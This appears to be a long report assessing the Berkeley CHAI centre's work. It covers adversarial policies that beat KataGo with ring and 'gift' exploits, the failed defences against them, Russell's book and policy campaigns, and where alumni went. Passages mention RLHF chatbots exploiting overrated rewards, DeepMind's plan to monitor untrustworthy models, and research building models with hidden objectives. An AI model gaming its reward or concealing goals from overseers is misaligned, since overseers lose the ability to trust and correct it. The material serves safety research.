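In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, it searches before each move, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo plays better than any human beyond about 128 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

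They again trained an opponent against a frozen victim, in this case KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't look inside it. A normal Go program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It didn't simulate KataGo's search, which would have taken too much computation.

The attacker started as a random network, which would have lost every game against a strong opponent and learned slowly, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

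The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Under the automatic scoring rules, a few stray attacker stones stopped KataGo's territory from counting. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, so the win looks like a technicality, though KataGo had trained under these rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

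They ran the attack again on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger one move before it loses the group. The attack also works on KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
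|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but slowly. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, and the attacker still wins most games. (With only 50 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

Training the attacker took 14% of the computing that KataGo itself had used. That was still about 2,223 days, or six years, on one V100 graphics processor, and it required about a million games. A version trained with half as much computing already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

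The attacker is bad at Go. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker.

### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the researchers. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

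Other players then used the ring against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code isn't public. Someone could therefore look for a weakness in an open system and use it on a closed one. The trained attacker did much worse against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A person who understands the idea can adapt it, but the attacker still chose its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo.

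This work does well on two of the tests for judging the center. People with no tie to Berkeley reproduced the result, and Wu changed how he trained KataGo within weeks of the paper's first version. The work was only partly novel, because Finbarr Timbers and colleagues were developing a similar attack against a private copy of AlphaZero at the same time. Their attack won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that this copy's strength was somewhere between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best, so their own result was the clearer demonstration.

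### Attempts at a defense

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, has started from positions in which the ring attack is under way. This training protected KataGo from the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor days. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the last figure comes from 40 games.

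Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later networks and tried two more. The first was to train KataGo against the newest attacker and then the attacker against the newest KataGo, over nine rounds. The second was to change the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, and Wu had suggested that it learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. They therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With heavy search, it played at the level of top human players.

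All three defenses failed against new attackers.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
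| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

The defenses made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's own summary, reports that the first attacker in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took much less computing than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side.

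Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that practices only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side ever attacks a ring, neither learns to protect one. Both Gleave's 2019 paper and the Go paper had suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried such methods in a different two-player game. They produced players that were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a new attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

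Volunteers still train KataGo, and the project released a large new network in April 2026. There appears to be no published attempt to attack it, so it is unknown whether the ring attack still works.

### How far the result carries

The Go result shows that a program can be far better than any human on average and still lose in a way that a beginner could learn to avoid, which rules out the reassuring reading of the 2019 experiments. Go should also have been an easy case. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, the program trains entirely against an opponent trying to beat it, and playing safely against the most dangerous opponent needn't make it play worse against ordinary ones.

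The result may still not carry over to other kinds of AI. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If self-play is to blame, there is no particular reason to expect a language model, which learns mostly from human writing, to share the flaw. Language models and image classifiers also fail on inputs that attackers design, but researchers established that separately. The Go work showed that greater capability had not fixed the problem in a field where AI was already far above human level.

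A contributor to the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested two explanations for the failure. KataGo might handle rings almost correctly and need a few bugs fixed, or new exploits might keep appearing however many are fixed, which would be much more worrying. The 2024 experiments somewhat favor the second explanation, since every defended program lost to some attack. But most of the new attacks still used rings, and they took more effort for each game won, so enough training might make KataGo impractical to exploit.

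The attackers also had a big advantage, because they practiced for a million games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. KataGo had been in public use for three years, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. An opponent who meets a system once is unlikely to find such a weakness. Reward learning, however, gives a machine an advantage similar to the attackers'. A chatbot in RLHF training also practices against a frozen network, the learned reward, and it gains whenever it finds an answer that the network overrates.

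The Go result weakens the hope that a capable system will behave reliably in unusual situations just because it performs well in normal ones. It is no evidence for or against Russell's argument about fixed objectives, because KataGo's objective throughout was to win.

### From Berkeley to FAR AI

Gleave had worked at Google DeepMind and earned his doctorate under Russell, according to his FAR AI biography. He founded FAR AI, a nonprofit research organization, with Karl Berzins in 2022. The Org's directory entry lists him at the center from August 2017 to December 2022, so he was probably still a student there when he co-founded FAR AI.

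The center's part in this line of work shrank with each paper. All six authors in 2019 were at Berkeley, and they published their code through the center's account. The Go paper had eleven authors. Gleave listed both Berkeley and FAR AI. Pelrine listed FAR AI, McGill University and the research institute Mila, while Tom Tseng, Nora Belrose and Joseph Miller listed FAR AI. Tony Wang was at MIT, and Viktor Pogrebniak gave no affiliation. Michael Dennis, Yawen Duan, Sergey Levine and Russell listed only Berkeley. Russell and Gleave belonged to the center, but a Berkeley affiliation doesn't establish whether Dennis, Duan and Levine did.

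Wang invented the attacker's search method, and Gleave managed the project and wrote the core of the paper. Dennis made the board position that gave the group the idea. Russell and Levine gave guidance and feedback. The 2024 paper on defenses had five authors. None listed Berkeley as an affiliation, and FAR AI's own funds supported three of them.

The center can fairly claim credit for the original idea and for training the person who pursued it. The Go paper was a joint effort, with FAR AI and MIT doing much of the work. The center had almost no direct role in the defense experiments, though those experiments are unlikely to have happened without the earlier papers.

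FAR AI has since grown quickly. In January 2026 it announced that it had secured over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The funders named in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. The total is more than Open Philanthropy gave for the Berkeley center's work over a decade, though the commitments may cover several years.

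*FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* describes the organization's in-house research, grants to others, tests of new models before release, and advice to AI companies and governments. FAR AI also runs a shared office in Berkeley and a series of alignment workshops, and planned to start a fellowship for more than 20 people a year. It says its research has influenced safety practices at major AI labs, but its funding announcement doesn't name a lab or a practice.

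Pelrine now heads FAR AI's technology work on frontier safety. Gleave is leading a project on hidden behavior in advanced models. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes the project as a contest between two sides, in which the researchers first build models with concealed objectives and then develop tools to find and remove those objectives.

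## Human Compatible and Stuart Russell's public work

Papers on assistance games and reward learning mostly reach specialists. Russell brought the same ideas to a wider audience, first in a popular book and a revised textbook, then in lectures, testimony and open letters. The popular book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, came out in October 2019, three years after the center opened.

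### The argument of the book

Russell argues that the standard model gets more dangerous as machines get more capable. People might be unable to correct a superintelligent machine, one far better than they are at almost every mental task, if its objective left out something they care about. He doesn't expect researchers to refrain from building one, because even human-level AI could be worth many trillions of dollars. Nobody knows when such machines will arrive or how long it will take to make them safe, so he wants safety research to start now. He also answers common reasons for dismissing the risk, and suggests that many AI researchers resist the subject because they see it as an attack on their field.

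His alternative has three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell wrote the principles in *Human Compatible* to guide designers and doesn't expect anyone to program them in directly. The cooperative game and the off-switch theorem express them mathematically.

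The term "preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and "behavior" includes any choice between options. The machine must also give at least a small probability to every logically possible preference, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose a machine gives one chance in a million to the idea that its owner cares about jigsaw puzzles. Twenty observations, each twice as likely if she cares as if she doesn't, multiply the odds by about a million and bring the probability to roughly one half. In practice no designer can list every possible preference, and the robots with missing features in Milli and colleagues' simulations went wrong for that reason.

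The book ends by calling for tighter governance of AI and discussing how much people should let machines do for them. Russell writes that people will need to become good at being human. Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist who reviewed the book for the *Church Times*, objected that Russell gives little sense of what this would involve. Russell's first principle partly explains the gap, since it makes the machine serve whatever people prefer and leaves people to work out what is worth wanting.

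### Reviews and readers

In his 2020 report on the center, Russell said he wanted the book to raise public understanding of AI risk without sensationalism and to begin converting AI researchers to a new way of thinking. Physics Today retells an example of such sensationalism from the book. At an off-the-record meeting, Russell guessed that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remarks with pictures of Terminator robots.

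*Human Compatible* received wide and mostly favorable coverage. The *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Economist* and many others reviewed or excerpted it. Ian Sample of the *Guardian* called it the year's most important book on AI. James McConnachie of *The Times* found it fascinating but thought the technical parts were too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy.

Russell's report also claims "best book" awards from the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Forbes*. "Awards" is probably too strong, since the four publications most likely put the book on their end-of-year lists of recommended books, as Five Books' *Books by Stuart Russell* did. The *Financial Times* also longlisted the book for its 2019 business book prize, which another book won.

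Three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, praised *Human Compatible*: Judea Pearl, Yoshua Bengio and Andy Yao. The Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman also praised it. Publishers collect such comments to sell books, and CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* prints some as advance praise. Pearl's comment is the most useful as evidence because it shows that the book changed the mind of at least one senior researcher. He wrote that it had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns about superintelligent machines.

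It is harder to say how many people read the book. Russell's account of its success includes no sales figure. CHAI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian editions, Russell announced a Mandarin edition for October 2020, and there is also a Russian one. On Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, the book had about 5,000 ratings in February 2026, three quarters of them four or five stars. People who rate a book are a small share of its readers and probably like it more than the average reader does.

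Academics outside computer science also discussed *Human Compatible*. Sociologists at UCLA organized a day-long symposium on the book, and the American Political Science Association held a special session on it in 2020. The pandemic postponed many events, including a similar one at UC San Diego.

### Doubts about the picture of AI

David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, criticized the book in a review for *Nature*, saying Russell hadn't convinced him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related argument in the *New York Times*. She doubted that a machine could ever outdo people's general, flexible intelligence and still be as fast, precise and programmable as a computer.

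Changes in AI since 2019 make Mitchell's argument look half right. Large language models can write, translate, program and hold a conversation at a computer's speed, so generality and speed do go together. But the models have lost much of a computer's programmability, since nobody can directly edit what they are trying to do. In the center's 2023 report, Russell and his staff wrote that engineers don't design these models in the traditional sense and that the models work according to unknown principles. If Mitchell's trade-off is real, it makes AI harder to control, which is Russell's point.

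Leslie and Mitchell also doubted that an intelligent machine would behave as Russell feared. In one of his thought experiments, people ask a machine to remove the acid from the oceans, and it finds a fast chemical method that uses up so much oxygen that everyone suffocates. Leslie saw no intelligence in such a machine. Mitchell thought that a machine couldn't be generally intelligent without common sense, values and social judgment.

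Russell defines intelligence more narrowly, as how well a machine's actions achieve its objectives. By that definition, the ocean machine could know that people need oxygen and still have no reason to care. The dispute is therefore about whether a machine that understands human values will also act on them.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, the chatbot had enough social understanding to identify vulnerable users, and training taught it to target them. But ordinary chatbots usually respect wishes that nobody spells out. If asked for a quick way to clear the oceans of acid, one will probably mention side effects, even though nobody wrote a penalty for suffocation. Chatbots learn this from human writing, whereas the machines in Russell's thought experiments get their objectives in a different way. So the critics have a point about the specific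 example, but a machine can understand people well and still treat them badly.

Other readers accepted the problem but doubted the solution. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review from the online AI safety community, raises the problem of fully updated deference. Russell's answer assumes that the machine has the right kind of model of people and can add preferences its designers forgot. The reviewer didn't see how this would solve the problem, even if all of it worked. The machine would also need a good model of human mistakes. The reviewer suspected that Russell had more to say than he put in the book, but Russell later conceded that the off-switch game is only a partial solution, which suggests that he didn't have a complete answer.

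### The textbook

The textbook probably reaches more future AI researchers than the popular book does. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (2020) changed the definition of an AI system so that an agent may be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it works for. A machine with a fixed, known objective is now a special case. The new edition also has sections on safe AI, privacy, fairness and the future of work. According to Russell, it includes most of the technical material from the center's main papers, so a student can learn the theory behind assistance games without reading them.

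Russell counted almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries that use the textbook, and cited a 2016 survey in *Nature* that found it the most widely adopted of about 80,000 computer science textbooks. CHAI can't take credit for that reach, since MIRI (2013) counted 1,200 universities three years before the center opened. The third edition, from 2009, already had a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. The center contributed a mathematical proposal for addressing those risks, whereas earlier editions had mainly warned students about them.

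Classroom teaching has also changed less than the new definition suggests. Most of the 28 chapters still cover standard subjects such as search, planning, logic and machine learning, usually with methods that take the objective as given. Teachers choose which chapters to assign, and nobody appears to have measured how many teach the material on uncertain objectives.

### Lectures, letters and testimony

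At the end of 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series, under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. One lecture dealt with warfare and one with the economy, and the other two followed the book's argument about where AI is heading and how to keep it under control.

Russell had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. In 2017 he worked with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small drones that kill political opponents. He presented it at a United Nations meeting on weapons. His 2020 report gives the film over 75 million views, but that figure came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, and nobody seems to have verified it.

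Russell links these weapons to the larger problem in two ways. If governments can't restrict machines that decide to kill people, they will probably find it even harder to restrict other kinds of AI. And if people do lose control of an AI system, a large supply of computer-controlled weapons will make the result worse.

Demand for Russell's views grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The center's next annual report counts hundreds of talks and media appearances and lists meetings with officials in the UK, the US, France, Singapore and elsewhere. In the UK, these included a Foreign Office consultation on existential risk in January 2023 and a meeting at 10 Downing Street on 20 March.

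Two days after the Downing Street meeting, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that Russell had signed. It asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major lab did so. Russell defended the letter on CNN, on US public radio and in the *Guardian*. In May he also signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

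In July 2023 Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He asked for a regulatory agency and for rules that would give people a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, ban algorithms that can decide to kill a human being, and require developers to shut down any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted regulators to take products that break the rules off the market. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, whose staff Russell had met in April, proposed a licensing system that September with his Republican counterpart, Josh Hawley. Congress hasn't enacted it.

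Russell's work with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, may have had a more lasting effect. According to the center's 2023 report, he began meeting its officials that January to revise their definition of AI. The 2019 definition covered systems that work toward "human-defined objectives". The version the OECD adopted in November 2023 refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which also covers a system that learned its goals in training. The EU used nearly the same words in its AI Act. Russell was only one of several experts involved, but the change fits his argument that a machine's real objective may not be the one its designers had in mind.

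Russell also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI there. Its name combines the concerns of two groups that have often argued with each other, researchers who worry about extreme risks and those who study present harms such as bias. In a *Newsweek* article that January, he compared the race to build human-level AI to a race toward the edge of a cliff.

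In October 2025 Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. More than 130,000 people have now signed. Russell said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, because it only asks developers to show first that the technology is safe. Still, the statement goes much further than the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, because it sets no end date.

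### The claim about the EU AI Act

In the center's report of 31 May 2023, Russell and his staff claimed that his involvement was "instrumental in elevating recommender systems to 'high-risk'" in the EU's AI Act. High-risk is the Act's category for uses that are legal but carry heavy duties, such as managing risks, controlling data quality, keeping technical records and reporting serious incidents. If the claim were right, it would be the clearest case of the center changing what companies have to do.

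The EU had not yet adopted its AI Act in May 2023. The European Commission had proposed one in 2021, and the Council, which represents the member governments, had agreed on its own version in December 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares those two texts with the European Parliament's versions, which are the only ones that list recommender systems as high-risk.

| Date | Text | Recommender systems on the high-risk list? |
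|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No |
| December 2022 | Council's position | No |
| May 2023 | Draft approved by Parliament's committees | Yes, for the largest platforms |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Yes, for the largest social media platforms |
| 2024 | The Act as adopted | No |

The center made its claim between the dates in the third and fourth rows of the table. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* (2023), written after the committee vote on 11 May, describes recommender systems as a recent addition to the list. The full Parliament approved the change on 14 June, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) places it at point 8(ab) of the Act's third annex.

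The entry covered only social media platforms with over 45 million users, as EUbusiness reported, and only when they recommend content that users have posted, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. An online shop's product suggestions would have been outside it. Under Parliament's rules, providers of some listed systems could also have argued that theirs wasn't high-risk, according to National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*.

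The final Act has no such entry. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, reproduces the final wording of point 8, which covers AI that helps judges and AI meant to influence elections. The European Commission lists the same two items on its site. Recommender systems don't appear under any of the other seven headings either. Parliament had added the election item in the same draft, next to the one on recommender systems, and the negotiators kept only the election item.

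The claim is therefore wrong about the law. It may be right about the draft, but the only support in the center's report is a line about multiple calls with members of Parliament and Commission negotiators. Parliament had its own reasons to act. In 2022 it passed the Digital Services Act, which already makes the largest platforms assess the risks from their recommender systems. Russell may have persuaded someone to extend that idea to the AI Act, or he may have supported a change that was coming anyway.

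The same report overstates the center's success in a US Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations. Jonathan Stray, the center's senior scientist, co-wrote a brief arguing that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm it uses. According to the report, participants cited the brief in the oral arguments, and the Court agreed that making platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong approach. In fact, the justices declined to decide how the law that protects platforms applies to recommendations.

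The EU has since amended the AI Act. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the 2026 changes put AI that forms part of very large platforms and search engines under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office. This change doesn't put recommender systems on the high-risk list.

### The warning and the remedy

Russell's two goals for the book have had very different results. The first, persuading people to take the risk seriously, has largely succeeded. In 2019 reviewers could still treat the subject as speculative. By May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the same statement as Russell on the risk of extinction from AI.

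It is less clear how much Russell contributed to this. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made a similar case to a wide audience in 2014, and Russell had written about the danger with Stephen Hawking and others that year, before the center existed. In its 2023 report, the center itself called the release of ChatGPT the turning point that moved the subject from hypothetical debate into mainstream discussion. Bengio praised *Human Compatible* in 2019 and became a leading campaigner on AI risk in 2023, but this doesn't show that the book persuaded him.

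Russell's particular contribution was probably his standing. Pearl contrasted him with "outside alarmists and futurists", and AI researchers found it difficult to dismiss a man whose textbook many of them had studied. The book and the lectures also gave him a prepared argument when journalists and officials suddenly wanted one. His influence depended more on the reputation he had earned long before 2016 than on the center's research.

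The second goal was to persuade the field to build machines that are uncertain about their objectives. In 2020 Russell wrote that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored", and by that standard his proposal has done poorly. The textbook is its biggest success. Researchers have extended the theory, but no frontier lab has said that it trains its main models by solving assistance games. The usual form of RLHF learns preferences from human behavior, as Russell's third principle requires, but does not keep the model uncertain about them, as his second requires.

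Russell's campaigns have done little to promote assistance games, his proposed remedy. The pause letter, the Senate testimony and the statement on superintelligence would all apply to any AI system, however it was built. That makes political sense, since it would be bad to legally require one unproven research method. He may hope that a demand for proof of safety would push companies toward methods that can supply it, such as assistance games. But the off-switch theorem holds only if the machine's prior and its model of people are sound, and nobody yet knows how to prove that for a large language model. A company that had to prove its system safe might have to build something quite different, or wait until such a proof is possible.

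## Where the doctoral students and postdocs went

Several companies that Russell wants governments to regulate now employ people trained at his center. Rohin Shah runs a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer works on model safety at OpenAI. Other alumni became professors or started safety organizations, and one appears to have gone to work for the state of California.

### Eighteen graduates

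CHAI's people page lists 15 former doctoral students, with five at safety organizations, five at large AI labs, three on university faculties and two at other companies. At least three entries are out of date. Daniel Filan has moved from MATS, which trains safety researchers, to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, according to METR's page *Daniel Filan*. Lawrence Chan appears to have left METR. Thanard Kurutach's last known employer is Cruise, a self-driving car company whose robotaxi business General Motors stopped funding in December 2024.

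The list of 15 also omits Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad, whom Russell named as recent graduates in 2023, and Scott Emmons, whom CHAI counts as an affiliate. Micah Carroll, Cassidy Laidlaw, Erik Jenner and Rachel Freedman are still on the list of current students. Freedman began in 2019, Carroll and Laidlaw in 2020 and Jenner in 2022, so some of them have probably graduated, but it is unclear where they work in 2026.

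The table adds Bajcsy, Rashidinejad and Emmons to the 15. "Probably" marks supervisors inferred from joint papers, and "(CHAI)" marks current posts supported only by CHAI's page. The last column is a judgment about how much credit CHAI can fairly claim for each person's training. The claim is strong if a CHAI professor supervised the doctorate and the research was on the center's subjects, and weak if most of the supervision came from elsewhere or the research had little to do with safety.

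| Graduate | Doctorate | Supervisors | First post | Post in 2026 | Center's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Shankar Sastry | Stanford | Professor, Stanford (CHAI) | Weak |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Russell, Dragan, Abbeel | MIT | Associate professor, MIT | Strong |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013–2018 | Dragan and Griffiths, for his work at CHAI | Waymo | Professor, Princeton | Partial |
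| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Ras Bodik, then CHAI faculty | DeepMind | Head of AGI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind | Partial |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Unconfirmed | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI (CHAI) | Partial |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Probably Russell | DeepMind | Google DeepMind (CHAI) | Strong |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Griffiths | Postdoc, Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI (CHAI) | Partial |
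| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2021 | Abbeel, Russell | Cruise | Unknown | Weak |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Russell | FAR AI | FAR AI | Strong |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Probably Dragan and Moritz Hardt | Postdoc | Meta (CHAI) | Strong |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Probably Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt | Center for AI Safety | Director, Center for AI Safety (CHAI) | Weak |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Russell | OpenAI | OpenAI (CHAI) | Strong |
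| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Abbeel, Trevor Darrell | OpenAI | OpenAI (CHAI) | Partial |
| Daniel Filan | Until 2024 | Russell | MATS | METR | Strong |
| Lawrence Chan | Left by 2023 | Dragan, Russell | Redwood Research | California emergency services office | Strong |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Until about 2023 | Probably Dragan and Claire Tomlin | Carnegie Mellon | Probably the same | Partial |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Until about 2023 | Probably Russell and Jiantao Jiao | Postdoc, Berkeley | Unknown | Partial |
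| Scott Emmons | Dates unconfirmed | Russell | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind (CHAI) | Strong |

Six of the 18 work at large AI labs, four at safety organizations and four at universities. At least eight work mainly on AI safety: Shah, Hadfield-Menell, Gleave, Hendrycks, Gates, Filan, Toyer and Emmons. Eight of the 15 on CHAI's own list began in 2016 or earlier, so Berkeley had admitted them before the center opened that August.

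The center sometimes overcounts its graduates. Russell (2022) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report* that six students had completed doctorates in the previous 18 months and listed the places that had hired them. One was Oregon State University, but it had hired Karthika Mohan, a postdoc with a doctorate from UCLA, so the correct number was five.

Russell argued in 2020 that 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016 were on topics directly related to the center's goals. That shows a shared interest, but her training came mostly from Sastry's lab. The equivalent figure for Fisac is 12 of 21 papers, and the case for the center's influence on him is stronger. According to Russell, Fisac's interest began with a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, and he went on to solve assistance games with realistic human models. However, the course took place before the center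 was founded.

Hendrycks is probably one of the two or three most influential people on the list, but the center had little to do with training him. His best-known doctoral paper introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that AI companies used for years to compare language models. He wrote it with Song, Steinhardt and four others, none of them on the center's core faculty. Andrew Critch, a CHAI scientist, co-wrote another of his papers, which tested models' grasp of moral judgments. Hendrycks now runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Russell signed.

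### Rohin Shah and Google DeepMind

Before he moved to the center in fall 2017, Shah studied program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do. According to his EA Forum biography, he has also run student groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. This fits CHAI's account that he was already worried about AI when he arrived.

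In three years at the center he worked on inferring preferences from the state of a room, on the *Overcooked* study and on the argument that an assistant should learn while it acts. He wrote his thesis on the first of these. DeepMind then hired him as a research scientist, and he now leads its AGI safety and alignment team, according to FAR AI's *Rohin Shah*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can do.)

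*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025 with Shah as the first of about thirty authors, sets out the company's plan for dealing with severe risks. It has two lines of defense against a model with the wrong goals. The first is better training, partly by using AI systems to help people judge answers that they couldn't judge alone. The second assumes that the training has failed, so the company would restrict the model's access and monitor what it does, as it might with an untrustworthy employee. In his 2017 critique of assistance games, Carey had asked for a similar safeguard, one that still works when the machine's objective is wrong.

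Neither line of defense is an assistance game, so Shah hasn't carried the center's main idea into the company's plan, although he wrote some of the best arguments for that idea. He and others probably brought their training and their concern about the problem. Dragan, Emmons and Alex Turner, a former CHAI research fellow, were also co-authors.

Dennis took a different line of research to the same company. In 2020 he, Russell, Critch and others published a method for building training environments automatically. Suppose a program designs mazes to train a robot. If the program earns points for making the mazes hard, it will soon design mazes with no exit. The method adds a second robot and rewards the designer for the gap between the two robots' scores. Both robots score 0 on an impossible maze and 1 on a trivial one, so the gap is 0 in either case. The designer earns a point only for a maze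 that the second robot can solve and the first can't. As the first robot improves, the designer has to find harder mazes, but they stay solvable.

This method is meant to make agents more capable and reliable in new surroundings, so a lab with no interest in safety would want it too. Training at CHAI doesn't by itself make Dennis a safety researcher, though he might well describe robustness as part of safety.

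### Dylan Hadfield-Menell and MIT

Hadfield-Menell has stayed closer to the center's original program than any other graduate. After a master's degree at MIT, he came to Berkeley in 2013, where his research turned toward safety. Three of the center's founding professors supervised him, and he was first author of the papers on CIRL, the off-switch game and inverse reward design. Russell wrote in 2020 that, as far as he knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about misalignment and the new model of AI. Job talks are rarely public, so this claim is hard to check.

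His 2021 thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one person hires another whose interests differ from hers. The obvious remedy is a contract, but no contract can list everything that might come up. A cleaner's contract won't mention a jigsaw puzzle on the rug, but a human cleaner steps around it because he knows how people feel about their puzzles and would be embarrassed, or lose his job, if he didn't. A written reward function is an incomplete contract too, and a robot vacuum cleaner lacks the knowledge to fill the gaps. The comparison suggests that some remedies lie outside the machine, in the institutions that make people behave well in situations their contracts don't cover.

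Dylan Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor and runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. On his web page, he describes three areas of work: examining the internals of AI systems, learning robustly from human feedback, and designing the social structures needed to oversee AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, gave him an early-career fellowship in 2022 for work on alignment.

Assistance games are only a small part of the Algorithmic Alignment Group's work. The group lists the 2025 paper on assistants that infer goals from conversation, along with work on the risks of models that anyone can download and on whether tests of AI models' cultural values are reliable. It also lists work on how companies' choices affect the misuse of video deepfakes, which a professor can publish more easily than an employee of one of those companies can.

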